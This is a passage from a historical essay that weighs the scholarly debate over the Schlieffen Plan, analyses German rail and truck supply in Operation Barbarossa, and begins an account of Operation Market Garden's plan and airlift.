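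Nobody can test either claim. Delbrück may have been too hopeful about Britain. Hew Strachan, in his chapter for Ehlert and colleagues, concludes that the British went to war for the sake of France, not Belgium. But Delbrück had at least asked whether this method could win the war, while the officers argued about who had misapplied it.

### Was there a Schlieffen Plan?

The historian Gerhard Ritter found Schlieffen's drafts among papers that American forces had taken to Washington, and published them in 1956. Schlieffen wrote six drafts and had doubts until late in the work. Ritter considered the plan rigid and very risky, with little chance of success. He laid most of the blame on the politicians, who had accepted a plan to invade neutral countries without discussing what would follow. His edition badly damaged Kuhl's claim by showing that Schlieffen himself had thought the army too weak.

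In 1999 Terence Zuber, a former U.S. Army officer, went further and denied that Germany had ever had a Schlieffen Plan. He noted that Schlieffen's memorandum required 96 divisions, counting about two to a corps, but Germany had 72 in 1906 and deployed 68 in the west in 1914. He called the missing units "ghost divisions". In his view, Schlieffen wrote the memorandum to argue for a bigger army, and officers such as Kuhl later presented it as a war plan to excuse their own failure.

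Zuber also used records that came to light after German reunification, including accounts of staff rides, exercises in which officers worked through an imaginary campaign. In these, Schlieffen often let the enemy attack first and then counterattacked near the German border. In his last war game, in November and December 1905, he stayed on the defensive on both fronts and used the railways to mass his troops against one invader after another. Zuber adds in *Inventing the Schlieffen Plan* that Schlieffen expected an advance east of Paris to stop on the Aisne, the Marne or the Seine. The memorandum supports this claim, and the Germans did stop on the Marne in 1914.

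Other historians disputed the main claim, and the argument filled some 290 pages of journal articles. In a chapter for Ehlert and colleagues, Robert Foley answered that Schlieffen used staff rides mostly to train officers and judge them for promotion. Kuhl had described how Schlieffen changed the course of an exercise to test a particular idea, by making things hard for one side and easy for the other. The General Staff sent reports on the rides to all 25 army corps, which it would hardly have done with its real war plans.

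Foley makes an exception for the 1905 staff ride, which several officers remembered as a test of the new plan. Zuber, relying on a 1938 article, describes three French attacks in the exercise, each of which Schlieffen beat with a counterattack in Belgium or Lorraine. Gerhard Gross, a German military historian and one of the volume's editors, found copies of documents from the ride in the papers of General Friedrich von Boetticher. They include maps of detailed advances round both the east and the west of Paris. Gross's evidence is closer to the event than the 1938 article, and it is hard to reconcile with Zuber's view that Schlieffen never practised such a march.

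The historians also argued about the missing troops. Holmes and Foley pointed out that Prussia had sent barely trained replacement units to war in 1866 and 1870. Germany also had spare battalions in 1905 that it could build new corps around, and in 1914 the war ministry raised four corps from scratch in six weeks. Schlieffen's extra corps therefore had some basis in reality. But six weeks after the war began, the right wing was already retreating from the Marne, so corps formed this way would have come too late to march round Paris.

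Zuber cites a German intelligence report of 1906 that Russia could still send about 25 divisions against Germany, and concludes that nobody would seriously have left East Prussia undefended. Foley cites a June 1905 letter to the chancellor in which Schlieffen called the Russian army less capable than people had assumed and said he expected it to get worse. A German observer who had followed the Russians in the field reported much the same. These sources are compatible, because Schlieffen could have known how many divisions Russia had and still thought they would fight badly.

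The strongest evidence against Zuber comes from the deployment plans, the yearly instructions that told each German army where to assemble and what to do first. The General Staff usually destroyed the plans once they expired, and an air raid in 1945 burned much of what remained. Summaries by German archivists survived in East Germany, and Ehlert and colleagues published them. In the main plan for 1905–06, Schlieffen put the entire army of 26 active corps and 20 reserve divisions north of Metz, ready to advance into France through Belgium and the Netherlands. He issued these instructions to real armies before he finished the memorandum.

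Holmes accepts that there was a Schlieffen Plan but says it was for a war in which Schlieffen expected no Russian army in his rear, so he set no six-week deadline. Moltke talked in May 1914 of beating France in six weeks. For a war on two fronts, according to Holmes, Schlieffen meant to wait for the French to leave their fortresses and then surround them. In his western staff ride of 1901, he won such a battle near the Rhine by the 23rd day of mobilisation and had nine corps on the eastern front by the 33rd.

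Schlieffen might not always have waited. Foley describes a second deployment plan for 1905–06 that put only 23 active corps and 16 reserve divisions in the west and also sent the armies through the Low Countries. If Schlieffen held back the other troops to use against Russia, as he had in earlier plans of this type, he was willing to go through Belgium in a two-front war as well.

Foley also defends the planners' reasoning. France was spending heavily on its fortresses in 1905, and German heavy guns could not yet break them, so an attacking army had to go around them. After 1910 Russia rebuilt its army and railways and cut the time it needed to mobilise. Moltke came to think that Germany had to win in the west quickly and soon, or not at all. Foley's argument explains why a sensible officer might have taken the risk, but it is little help in judging how likely the plan was to work. Moltke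 said in May 1914 that he would do what he could, and that "we are not superior to the French."

Most contributors to the debate now reject both Kuhl's view that the plan was a perfect recipe and Zuber's view that it was invented. Gross agrees with Zuber that the memorandum was not a finished operational plan and calls it guidance for Schlieffen's successor. He and his fellow editors conclude that Moltke's later deployment plans were based on Schlieffen's idea of enveloping the French from the north, and that Schlieffen was less dogmatic than his admirers had claimed. Zuber has not changed his mind, and he refused to let the editors print his chapter in the English edition of their book. Historians still disagree about what Schlieffen would have done in 1914.

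### Would a stronger right wing have reached Paris?

Moltke may have been 14 corps short, but John Keegan, a British military historian, argued in 1998 that another 14 would not have fitted on the roads.

Keegan estimated that a corps marching on one road stretched for 29 kilometres and could cover about 32 kilometres in a day. When the first company stopped for the night, the last wagon would have moved only about three kilometres. The rear would have to march through the night or fall a day behind, and the corps could not fight as a whole until the rear caught up. With two roads, each column would be 14.5 kilometres long, and at 4 kilometres an hour the rear would arrive about three and a half hours after the front.

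Another common figure for the length of a corps is 50 kilometres, perhaps because some writers count supply wagons that others leave out. At that length, the rear of a corps on a single road would arrive a day and a half after the front.

Keegan then spread 30 corps across a front of 300 kilometres, or 10 kilometres per corps. Parallel roads lay one to two kilometres apart, so a corps might have seven of them. He concluded that even seven roads were too few for the rear to catch up by nightfall, and that adding troops to the right wing was therefore pointless. But by his own figures, a corps divided among seven roads would form columns about four kilometres long, and the rear would arrive an hour after the front. His conclusion holds only if most of those roads could not carry guns and wagons, or did not run in the right direction.

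Judging by Schlieffen's figures, good roads seem to have been scarce, at least at the start. He meant to send eight active corps and five cavalry divisions across the Meuse north of Liège on five roads. Seven reserve corps were to follow the right wing, and he wanted the eight new corps on or behind that wing too. The table shows how long the column on each road would have been if all these corps had used the same five roads, and how many days the last man would have trailed the first. It leaves out the cavalry.

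| Troops on the five roads | At 29 km per corps | At 50 km per corps |
|---|---|---|
| 8 active corps | 46 km, 1.5 days | 80 km, 2.5 days |
| 15 corps, with the reserve corps | 87 km, 2.7 days | 150 km, 4.7 days |
| 23 corps, with the new corps as well | 133 km, 4.2 days | 230 km, 7.2 days |

This exaggerates the problem, because the armies could spread out over more roads after crossing the Meuse, and not every reserve corps would have used that crossing. But it shows why adding corps would not have strengthened the attack proportionally. Only the troops near the front could fight on the first day of a battle, and each corps added behind them would have arrived later than the one ahead of it. Moltke had even less room than Schlieffen, because he gave up the Dutch roads and railways.

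Schlieffen saw part of the difficulty. He wrote that railway capacity would decide how many of the new corps could join the right wing, and that the rest could go to Metz if necessary. But trains could carry the corps only as far as the Belgians had left the lines intact. From there they would have had to walk behind armies that were already marching as fast as they could. Schlieffen did not explain how six of these corps would reach Paris in time to encircle it. Keegan thought the plan failed at this point, and this part of his case does not depend on the disputed number of roads.

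Limited road capacity does not justify all of Moltke's decisions. Extra corps a few days behind the right wing could have besieged Antwerp and Maubeuge, freeing the fighting units that stayed behind to do so. The two corps that Moltke sent to East Prussia had already fitted on the roads. They might have helped him hold the Marne, but they were far fewer than the 13 corps Schlieffen had wanted for getting round Paris.

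### What better execution could have changed

Schlieffen's memorandum was a reasonable study of how to attack France in 1905, when Russia was weak, though even then it did not guarantee victory. Moltke used the same basic idea against more enemies and with about 70 per cent of the troops. By early September the French had retreated behind the Marne, as Schlieffen had feared, and Moltke had too few corps to go round Paris. Fast radios and a perfect understanding between Kluck and Bülow would not have made up for the missing corps.

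It is harder to say whether Moltke's plan was a failure of insight. If he believed he had enough troops, he was wrong about his own means. Holmes thinks he shared a common belief of the time that the moral advantage of attacking could make up for a lack of numbers. But Moltke's doubts in 1914 suggest that he may have judged the odds fairly well and gambled because he thought waiting would be worse. In that case he knowingly made a bad bet, which is neither a false belief nor a mistake in carrying out the plan.

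In a narrower sense, the 1914 campaign can still be called a failure of execution. Mistakes in command and communication help explain why the Germans retreated on 9 September and where they ended up. With better coordination, they might have dug in closer to Paris and kept more of northern France.

Better execution would most plausibly have had a larger effect earlier, on the Meuse on 23 August. Schlieffen had hoped that the French would attack, since that would save him the march round Paris, and in August 1914 they did. Hausen might have trapped their Fifth Army if Moltke and the neighbouring commanders had agreed on where he should strike. Losing that army could have crippled Joffre's counterattack two weeks later. It would not have guaranteed a German victory, since France had four other armies in the field.

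## Why did supply fail in Operation Barbarossa, and could the planners have known?

In 1914 the German right wing outran its railways after marching about 500 kilometres. In 1941 the German army had trucks as well as horses, but Moscow lay 1,070 kilometres beyond the border. Three army groups invaded the Soviet Union on 22 June, with North heading for Leningrad, Centre for Smolensk, on the road to Moscow, and South for Kiev. Franz Halder, the chief of the army general staff, had led the planning. Eduard Wagner, the quartermaster general, had to supply nearly 150 German divisions once they crossed the border.

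Few historians doubt that supply problems slowed the Germans. They disagree about whether those problems kept the Germans from taking Moscow, and about how much of the blame belongs to the plan, to the people running the railways, or to Hitler.

### From the factory to the front

A shell from a German factory went by train to the border, by another train across conquered territory, by truck from the railhead, and often by horse-drawn wagon for the last stretch. A delay at any stage left the later stages short of supplies.

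The Germans had prepared well as far as the border. *The Influence of Railways on Military Operations in the Russo-German War 1941–1945* (Davie, 2017) describes how 30,000 workers used 300,000 tons of steel to improve the railways through occupied Poland. They raised the capacity of the lines running east across the Vistula from 198 pairs of trains a day to 468.

The railways on the Soviet side could carry only about half as much as those on the German side. The Soviet Union had occupied eastern Poland in 1939 and had not yet rebuilt the weak lines there. The worst stretch, from Brest to Minsk, was on Army Group Centre's route. Soviet rails were also about nine centimetres further apart than European ones, so the Germans had to either transfer supplies to captured Soviet trains or move the rails closer together. They did some of both, but Soviet railwaymen had evacuated most of their locomotives.

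Moving the rails went fairly fast. Halder noted before the invasion that one railway battalion could convert about 20 kilometres a day, according to *The Eastern Front at the Turning Point*, a CIA article comparing his diary with a wartime American estimate. By 8 August the engineers had converted 16,148 kilometres of track, 4,414 of them in Army Group Centre's area.

The railways also depended on depots about 80 kilometres apart. Each steam locomotive ran back and forth between two of them, and crews there gave it coal, water and repairs. Soviet railwaymen wrecked the depots as they left, and Davie estimates that each wrecked depot denied the Germans 100 kilometres of track. The German engineers were trying to stay within seven days of the advancing armies, so they left depots, signals and telephones to the railway administrations behind them. The administration for Army Group Centre's rear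 area opened in Brest with 60 men and no telephones or route maps, and had to send locomotives out for days at a time to explore the network. In September the SS murdered the administration's entire printing staff in a massacre of Jews.

The railhead, the last station supply trains could reach, moved east in jumps. On 3 July European-gauge trains reached Baranovichi, and captured Soviet trains went on to Minsk. By 31 July soldiers were unloading supplies at Orsha, and by 28 August at Smolensk.

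Wagner's heavy truck columns carried supplies forward from the railhead. The army had raised their capacity from 19,000 to 60,000 tons for the invasion by taking trucks from the German railways and other civilian owners. According to the blog Weapons and Warfare, the fleet contained some 2,000 types of vehicle, many from occupied countries, so mechanics must have struggled to find spare parts.

German infantry divisions moved most of their loads by horse. American analysts estimated in 1942 that each division had more than 800 horse-drawn vehicles and needed about 34 metric tons of fodder a day, slightly more than its men's food weighed. The German army took about 640,000 horses into the campaign, and by early December the cold was killing 1,100 of them a day.

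### The planned pause

The planners put the army's needs at 32,000 tons a day, which meant 24 trains for each army group. Davie calculates from the size of the truck fleet that trucks could supply the army up to about 300 kilometres from its depots. The planners therefore divided the campaign into two bounds with a stop in between. In the first bound, trucks would supply the armies from the Polish border while they destroyed the Red Army near the frontier. Trains would then fill new depots about 400 kilometres further on, including Army Group Centre's at Minsk. From there, trucks would support a second decisive battle around Smolensk. Davie puts Smolensk another 400 kilometres away, so by his calculation the second bound was already too long for the trucks when it was planned.

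The generals expected the whole campaign to last between 11 and 14 weeks, including three weeks for replenishment, as Megargee, in *Rejecting Catastrophe*, reports.

The first stage of the advance went as the planners had hoped. *The Crucial Role of the Operational Artist* (Ruppelt, 2017), a study by a German officer, reports that Army Group Centre had captured 290,000 prisoners and 2,500 tanks near Minsk by the end of June. The panzer groups, Centre's armoured spearheads, drove on to Smolensk without waiting, and the battle there lasted until early August. Centre then stayed roughly where it was for more than a month, longer than the planned pause, but Davie finds that it still lacked the supplies to go on to Moscow.

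One reason was that the fighting did not stop. Soviet troops kept counterattacking at Smolensk, and on 31 July Army Group Centre's commander, Fedor von Bock, wrote that he had almost no reserves left to meet them. In the first half of August the German armies in the east fired 340 trainloads of ammunition, or about 23 a day. At the end of July only 30 to 40 supply trains of all kinds had reached them each day. The guns used shells as fast as they arrived, so the depots could not build up a stock.

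The other reason was that the railway troops had two conflicting jobs, as Halder saw on 3 August. They had to lay simple lines quickly to keep up with the panzers, but also build lines that could carry many trains to fill Wagner's depots.

### What the trucks could deliver

A simple formula gives the tonnage that trucks can bring forward each day:

daily tons = (capacity of the trucks in working order ÷ days per round trip) − fuel the trucks burn

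On 15 July Army Group Centre's working trucks could carry 30,700 tons. Davie's planning figures imply that each truck was supposed to drive about 300 kilometres a day, including the empty return trip. If a truck with a five-ton load burned 50 litres of fuel per 100 kilometres on bad roads, a round trip to a front 400 kilometres away would use fuel weighing about 6 per cent of its load. At 670 kilometres, the figure would be about 10 per cent.

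The distances that matter most for Army Group Centre are 400 and 670 kilometres. Halder uses 400 kilometres for the stretch from the Smolensk railhead to Moscow, and Davie uses the same figure for the stretch from Minsk to the front beyond Smolensk. Moscow was about 670 kilometres from the Minsk depots. The last column of the table shows the result if dust, breakdowns and queues had halved the trucks' daily distance.

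| Distance from railhead | Round trip at 300 km a day | Tons delivered a day | Tons delivered at 150 km a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 km | 2.7 days | 10,800 | 5,400 |
| 670 km | 4.5 days | 6,200 | 3,100 |

Army Group Centre's 24 trains a day would have brought about 10,800 tons. At the planned pace, its trucks could barely have carried all of that 400 kilometres from the railhead, and little more than half of it 670 kilometres. Moving the railhead from Minsk to Smolensk would have helped as much as adding working trucks with 23,000 tons of capacity.

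Martin van Creveld concluded in *Supplying War* that the Germans would have needed at least ten times as many vehicles to reach Moscow by road alone. The formula gives a roughly similar result. If trucks covered 150 kilometres a day, the entire fleet, with a capacity of 60,000 tons, could have carried about 3,500 tons a day from the border to Moscow. The army needed nine times as much.

The trucks did not keep up the planned pace for long. By 10 July, less than three weeks into the campaign, a quarter of the heavy transport was out of action. On 18 November Halder recorded that the army had lost 30 per cent of the 500,000 cars and trucks it had started with, and that another 55 per cent needed repair.

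### Trains needed and trains received

Most of the figures for train arrivals come from reports that Halder copied into his diary. The figures for early November come from the historian David Stahel.

| Period | Front | Trains needed a day | Trains that arrived a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of July | All three army groups | 72 | 30–40 |
| 11 September | All three army groups | 72 | 59 |
| September | Centre | 24 | 29 |
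| Early November | Centre | 32 | 16 |

Centre could receive more trains than planned and still run short, because the target of 24 trains covered only fuel, ammunition and some of the food and fodder. It included no replacement soldiers, horses or equipment. Davie notes that later in the war an army group needed 75 trains a day in normal conditions and more than 100 during heavy fighting. Centre's good figures for September therefore don't show that it was well supplied when it attacked towards Moscow on 30 September. On 26 September Halder complained that the three army groups would get 26 trains of fuel a day when they needed 30.

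Rail traffic fell in the autumn and then partly recovered. By late November Army Group Centre was getting 31 trains a day, though six or seven of them stopped short of its main bases at Smolensk and Gomel. German locomotives could not withstand the cold, and most had to stay outside because there were few covered depots. In the last four weeks of 1941 an average of 47.5 pairs of trains a day crossed into the occupied territories, against a target of 100 to 170. By February 1942 at least 70 per cent of the German locomotives in those territories had broken down.

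### Was it the plan or the railwaymen?

Van Creveld argued that supply failed because engineers did not convert enough of the railway in time and the army had too few working trucks to make up the difference. His account implies that the campaign was beyond Germany's means from the start.

In *The Influence of Railways*, Davie instead thinks that the engineers had converted enough track by August to support an advance, but that the Germans ran the railways badly. Army Group Centre's transport officer did not realise until August that he could not reach his 24 trains a day unless somebody unloaded them on arrival. Wagner was in charge of supply from the railheads onward, a different headquarters ran the trains, and the state railway took over further back. In *What were the main reasons for the German defeat in the East?*, Davie blames the German failure on infighting between departments and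 a misunderstanding of how Soviet railways worked, noting that railwaymen in the southern United States and on Britain's Great Western Railway had changed the gauge of large networks in days.

Before the war, Soviet railwaymen carried almost as much freight as the Americans, with little more track and rolling stock than Germany had. They ran long trains, nearly all at the same slow speed, so that trains did not have to wait for faster ones to pass. This method suited poor track and simple signals, and the Germans could have copied it.

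If Davie is right, poor execution caused a good part of the shortage, and better management would have got more trains to the depots in July and August. But even perfect management would only have met the target of 24 trains a day for each army group, which was too low for anything except a short war.

### What the planners knew

Halder and Wagner knew roughly how far trucks could go, and had built a pause into the campaign for that reason. They knew much less about the railways they were going to capture. When the army asked its contact at the German state railway about the Soviet network in 1940, he had no information, because nobody had told the railway that the Soviet Union was a target. Davie shows that some information was available in Germany. A leading German railway journal regularly published articles about Soviet railways, and one of its contributors, Otto Wehde-Textor, had lived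 in Minsk. In 1940 he accurately described the condition of the lines in occupied Poland.

The army's own exercises also revealed problems with the plan. In early December 1940 the high command tested it in a war game, and the players ran into trouble with numbers, distances, supply, repairs and time. Weapons and Warfare reports that map exercises that month found the German forces barely sufficient. Further exercises over the winter showed the same weaknesses, including overlong supply lines. Ruppelt says that Hitler and Halder both learned of the later results but that neither changed the plan. He blames Halder in particular for not confronting Hitler with the risks in December.

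The planners could accept these warnings because they were counting on a quick victory near the border. They meant to destroy the Red Army before it could withdraw behind the Dvina and Dnieper rivers. According to the minutes of one planning conference, in the Nuremberg Trials Project at Harvard Law School, it was essential that the Russians "should not take up positions in the rear again", and the whole operation would need 130 to 140 German divisions. Halder believed that the Soviet armies would have to stand and fight for the factories and raw materials of the Baltic states and Ukraine.

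He was right that many Soviet troops would stand near the border, and the Germans captured them in huge numbers. But he was wrong about the reserves behind them. In June 1941 another five Soviet armies were already assembling as a group east of the Dnieper, and the Soviet state could raise new divisions faster than the Germans destroyed the old ones.

German estimates of Soviet strength rose in the months before the invasion. In February 1941 Halder told Hitler to expect 155 divisions. By April the intelligence staff had counted 207, and on the eve of the invasion the figure was 221. Halder did not change the plan or ask for more troops. On 11 August he wrote in his diary that "we have underestimated the Russian colossus". He noted that the Germans had expected about 200 divisions and had now counted 360, though the new ones were often badly armed and badly led.

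The Soviets had moved some of the 360 divisions from elsewhere, and many were new. According to Weapons and Warfare, the Soviet Union sent 97 existing divisions west in the summer of 1941 and created 194 more during the year. The divisions travelled by rail. Davie writes that experts in Berlin had expected the Soviet railways to be in too poor a state to bring up reinforcements, but the railways lost about 40 per cent of their network and only 15 per cent of their locomotives, which left them with more engines per kilometre of track than before the war.

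German intelligence could not have predicted the exact number of new Soviet divisions, but it knew so little about the Soviet armed forces that a cautious planner would have prepared for a larger enemy than he could count. Military History Visualized's *Operation Barbarossa* quotes one description of the Soviet high command that ended with "details are unknown".

### How the forecast of a short war made the numbers fit

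The forecast that the campaign would last 11 to 14 weeks affected almost every figure in the supply plan, and the planners' assumptions were reasonable if the war ended in September. They expected the army to need few replacements, so they left these out of the daily tonnage. The trucks would have to last only until the autumn, so their rate of wear mattered less. The railways would manage on light repairs, because the army would go home before its locomotives needed sheds against the cold.

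The Germans had expected the war to be over within 14 weeks of invading on 22 June, or by 28 September. Army Group Centre began its attack on Moscow two days later.

The army also ran short of men. Weapons and Warfare gives the replacement pool as 385,000 soldiers. By 31 August the army had lost about 409,000 men and received 217,000 replacements, and the high command had sent 21 of its original 24 reserve divisions to the front.

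The forecast also protected the plan from criticism. When an exercise showed that supplies would run out if the campaign went on too long, a planner could answer that it would be over by then. The exercise could not test that answer, because its players worked from the same assumptions about the Red Army. The supply plan therefore failed because the planners misjudged the enemy, though their arithmetic about trucks and trains was roughly right for the war they expected.

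Stahel (2009), in *Operation Barbarossa and Germany's Defeat in the East*, traces the problem back further, arguing that German staff officers had failed to learn from the supply troubles of 1914. Davie's account of German doctrine supports him. Traditionally, an army could carry or requisition enough to reach the decisive battle ahead of its supply trains, which would catch up in time for the pursuit. Officers trained in this way gave supply a low priority, and their quick victory over France in 1940 gave them little reason to change.

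### An American calculation

In the winter of 1941–42, American analysts tried to work out how badly supply problems had hurt the Germans. The United States had just entered the war and wanted to know whether Germany could defeat the Soviet Union in 1942. The analysts worked for the Office of the Coordinator of Information, which soon became the Office of Strategic Services (OSS), a forerunner of the CIA. Their 166-page report, *The German Supply Problem on the Eastern Front*, is dated 25 March 1942.

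They had very little information. They reconstructed the campaign division by division, largely from the *New York Times*, and divided it into eight periods and three sectors. For each period they estimated how many divisions had spent how many days in each of seven kinds of action, from sieges to heavy fighting. They then estimated, partly from American army tables, how much one division used in a day of each kind. By their estimate, an infantry division in heavy fighting used 1,364 short tons a day (a short ton is about 907 kilograms), of which 1,145 were ammunition.

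They also estimated what the railways could carry. They identified ten usable lines, assumed that the Germans would convert the gauge quickly, and allowed 45 trains a day on each double-track line and 15 on each single-track line. After subtracting trains for wounded men, reserves and soldiers on leave, they were left with 275 supply trains a day as far as the main bases.

The analysts concluded that Germany had no general shortage of supplies. They thought railway deliveries had fallen short in some periods, but that trucks could have made up the difference. They interpreted lulls in the fighting as time spent stockpiling for the next push.

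The CIA article later compared the report with Halder's diary. The report's conclusions were roughly right, but many of its figures were far off.

| Quantity | American estimate | Halder's diary |
|---|---|---|
| German divisions at the start | 195 | 141 |
| Ammunition used a day, first half of August (short tons) | 66,000 | 8,200 |
| Fuel needed a day, late September (short tons) | 6,500 | 11,100 |
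| Supply trains a day reaching the main bases | 275 | 59 in September |

The analysts overestimated both what the Germans needed and what their trains could carry, and the two errors largely cancelled out. Their agreement with the diary about the pauses is therefore weaker support than it seems, since a wide range of wrong numbers would have led them to the same conclusion. The article suggests that their biggest error in estimating German needs was to assume that Germany would replace its divisions' losses of men and equipment during the campaign. The German planners intended to replace them only after it was over.

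### The quarrel over Moscow

Hitler and Halder had not agreed on what the army should do after the first victories. Hitler wanted the Soviet Union's economic resources, above all the grain of Ukraine, the coal and industry of the Donets basin and the arms factories of Leningrad. Halder wanted Moscow, which he saw as the centre of Soviet government and communications. In December 1940 Hitler told Halder that Moscow was not very important, and he put Leningrad first in his invasion directive.

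According to Ruppelt, Halder went on planning as though they agreed. He gave Centre the most divisions and left the rest for later, expecting events to prove him right. In January 1941 he wrote that the purpose of the operation was "not clear". The question came up in mid-July, when the panzers reached Smolensk. Heinz Guderian, who commanded one of Centre's two panzer groups, recalled in *Heinz Guderian during the opening stage of the Operation Barbarossa, 1941* that his orders took him as far as the Smolensk area, where he was to receive new ones.

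In July Hitler decided to send one of Centre's panzer groups north and the other south to help the neighbouring army groups. Halder and Bock argued for advancing on Moscow instead, and on 18 August Halder submitted a memorandum making that case, with the support of the army group commanders. Hitler overruled him two days later. Part of Centre's armour turned south and helped destroy the Soviet armies around Kiev. Hitler called the battle the greatest in history, and Halder called it the greatest strategic blunder of the campaign. On 6 September Hitler ordered the attack on Moscow after all.

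### Could the Germans have reached Moscow in August?

The American historian R. H. S. Stolfi argued in *Hitler's panzers east* (1991) that Hitler lost the war by this decision, and that supply would not have stopped Army Group Centre if it had gone straight on.

Stolfi started from Wagner's review of 15 July. Army Group Centre then had 45,450 tons of truck capacity, about a third of it under repair. The head of army transport had promised 14 trains a day, or 6,300 tons, to the depots around Minsk. Wagner judged that Centre could attack Moscow with 17 divisions, seven of them armoured or motorised, while the rest held the line at Smolensk. In his own scenario, Stolfi moved the attack to about 13 August. By then Centre would have finished the battle of Smolensk, rested for a week and built up its stocks. It would also have been receiving about 24 trains a day, with railheads at Orsha and Smolensk.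 Stolfi thought it could then have attacked Moscow at full strength.

The July version looks doubtful under the truck formula. At the planners' average of 237 tons per division per day, 17 divisions near Moscow would have needed about 4,000 tons a day. Hauling this from Minsk would have taken two thirds of Centre's working trucks even at the planned pace. The other third could have brought Centre's remaining 34 divisions less than half of what they needed. Troops on the defensive use less fuel, but these divisions were under constant Soviet attack and using a lot of ammunition.

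The August version is stronger. With railheads at Smolensk, the trucks could have hauled 24 trainloads a day as far as Moscow if they had kept to the planned pace. Halder noted on 7 August that heavy trucks could bridge the 400 kilometres from the railheads to Moscow. The autumn offensive also supports Stolfi's argument. Army Group Centre attacked from the same area at the end of September with about 29 trains a day and worn-out vehicles, lost weeks to mud in October, and still came within sight of Moscow. An attack in mid-August would have had almost seven more weeks before the mud.

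But Stolfi probably dated the railway conversion too early. He wrote that the Germans had converted the line to Minsk by early July and to Smolensk before the end of the month. Davie used Army Group Centre's own maps, which show the European gauge ending at Baranovichi on 3 July and trains unloading at Orsha, 100 kilometres short of Smolensk, on 31 July. The map showing a converted line at Smolensk dates from 28 August. So the trucks would have had further to drive in mid-August than Stolfi allowed.

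Stahel studied the war diaries of Army Group Centre's two panzer groups and concluded that the first weeks of fighting had worn them down so badly that the whole invasion was already in trouble. Halder's diary partly supports him. By 28 August the share of tanks ready for combat varied from 83 per cent in some panzer divisions to 24 per cent in others. A week's rest would not have repaired them without spare parts, which had to come on the same trains as the fuel and shells.

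Ruppelt reports that most historians now doubt the Soviet Union would have collapsed even if Army Group Centre had reached Moscow. The Soviet Union had already moved much of its government and industry east. On 2 October 1941 General Georg Thomas, who ran the armed forces' economic office, warned that losing both Moscow and Leningrad would not decisively damage Soviet military and economic strength. Stolfi's case that an August attack could have got closer to Moscow than the real one did is therefore reasonable, but his case that it would have won the war is much weaker.

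### Halder's version

After the war, Halder shaped how many people understood these events. In November 1945 he drafted a memorandum for the surviving generals that blamed Hitler for the conduct of the war and the SS for its crimes. He then guided the German officers who wrote studies for the U.S. Army. According to Davie, these officers consistently attributed the defeat to Hitler's poor strategic decisions and interference in operations, and to the Red Army overwhelming them with men and equipment. The U.S. Army's 1955 history of the campaign drew partly on Halder's own studies, and later writers, including Ruppelt, have relied on that history.

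The generals' account left out much of what they had done. In March 1941 Hitler had told them that this would be a war of annihilation, and the army took part in the murder of prisoners and civilians that followed. Its treatment of the population also worsened its supply problems. Partisans attacked the long supply lines, and commanders had to take troops from the front to guard them.

Records from the time largely support Halder on the quarrel over Moscow. The diaries of Bock and of Hitler's army aide, Gerhard Engel, show that the generals opposed the turn away from Moscow and that Hitler overruled them. But Halder's own diary weakens the rest of his case, because it records judgements that Hitler had not forced on him. On 3 July 1941 he wrote that the Germans had won the campaign within two weeks. In August he admitted that he had misjudged the size of the Red Army, and in September he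 still wanted to go on to Moscow with fewer men, tanks and trucks than he had started with.

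## Why did Operation Market Garden fall short at Arnhem?

By September 1944 the Allies had the same kind of supply trouble that had slowed the Germans in 1914 and 1941. They had crossed France and entered Belgium in six weeks, and *Fighting in the North*, a chapter of the U.S. Army's official history, describes their supply lines as "intolerably stretched" by mid-September. Dwight Eisenhower, the Supreme Commander, and Field Marshal Bernard Montgomery, who led the northern army group, both wanted to cross the Rhine before shortages forced a halt and the Germans recovered behind it.

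The Allies also had a large force, the First Allied Airborne Army, that had been waiting in England since August. Planners had considered 18 airborne operations, but the armies on the ground had usually been about to overrun the target before anyone could take off. The generals in Washington wanted to see what a big airborne attack could do deep in enemy territory, and *Fighting in the North* lists the hope of using these troops among Eisenhower's reasons for agreeing to Market Garden.

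### The plan

*Operation MARKET-GARDEN*, by Charles MacDonald, who wrote the U.S. Army's official history of the campaign, describes the plan, and his *Invasion From the Sky* covers the first three days of fighting. An earlier plan, Comet, would have used one and a half divisions to seize the river crossings near Arnhem. The planners doubted that this was enough and cancelled it on 10 September. The same day, Montgomery proposed a version with three and a half divisions, and Eisenhower approved it. "Market" was the airborne part and "Garden" the ground advance.

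The American 101st Airborne Division would land nearest the British lines, the American 82nd in the middle and the British 1st Airborne Division at Arnhem. A Polish parachute brigade would join the British two days later. The British XXX Corps ("Thirty Corps") under Lieutenant General Brian Horrocks would attack an hour after the first parachutists jumped, with the Guards Armoured Division in front. The National Army Museum puts Eindhoven 20 kilometres from the corps' start line, Nijmegen 85 and Arnhem 100. Two other corps would attack, one on each side, to widen the corridor.

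Horrocks expected to reach Arnhem before the end of 20 September, and the IJsselmeer, a large lake 159 kilometres from his start line, within six days. He had one main road. He told a briefing that he would send 20,000 vehicles up it in 60 hours, or five to six a minute, day and night, driving two abreast with no traffic allowed south. The fields on both sides were soft and full of ditches, so tanks could seldom leave the road.

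The road crossed several rivers and canals, and the troops who went furthest depended on every bridge behind them. The table lists the main crossings from south to north.

| Crossing | Division | When the Allies had a usable crossing |
|---|---|---|
| River Dommel, Eindhoven | 101st | Noon, 18 September |
| Wilhelmina Canal, Son | 101st | 06:45, 19 September, on a temporary bridge |
| River Dommel, St Oedenrode | 101st | Evening of 17 September |
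| Willems Canal and river Aa, Veghel | 101st | Afternoon of 17 September |
| River Maas, Grave | 82nd | Afternoon of 17 September |
| Maas–Waal Canal, Heumen | 82nd | About 19:00, 17 September |
| River Waal, Nijmegen | 82nd | 19:10, 20 September |
| Lower Rhine, Arnhem | British 1st | Never (the British held the north end from 17 to 20 September) |

### The airlift

The flights on 17 September went better than the air staffs had expected. They had prepared to lose up to 30 per cent of their transport planes and gliders, but lost 2.8 per cent. About 20,000 men landed in an hour and twenty minutes, nearly all of them in the right place.

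Lewis Brereton, the American general who commanded the Airborne Army, deserves some of the credit for the decision to fly by day. WW2 Today's *Aspects of Arnhem* explains that he controlled both the airborne troops and the aircraft, so the choice between day and night was his. In daylight, anti-aircraft gunners could clearly see the slow, unarmoured transport planes. At night, German fighters were still dangerous, and a night drop in Normandy in June had scattered the parachutists over the countryside. *The Royal Air Force and Airborne Operations, Normandy to Varsity, 1944-45* (2019) observes that historians have tended to treat Normandy and Arnhem in isolation. When the two are compared, Brereton's choice of daylight looks like a sound response to the scattered drop in Normandy.

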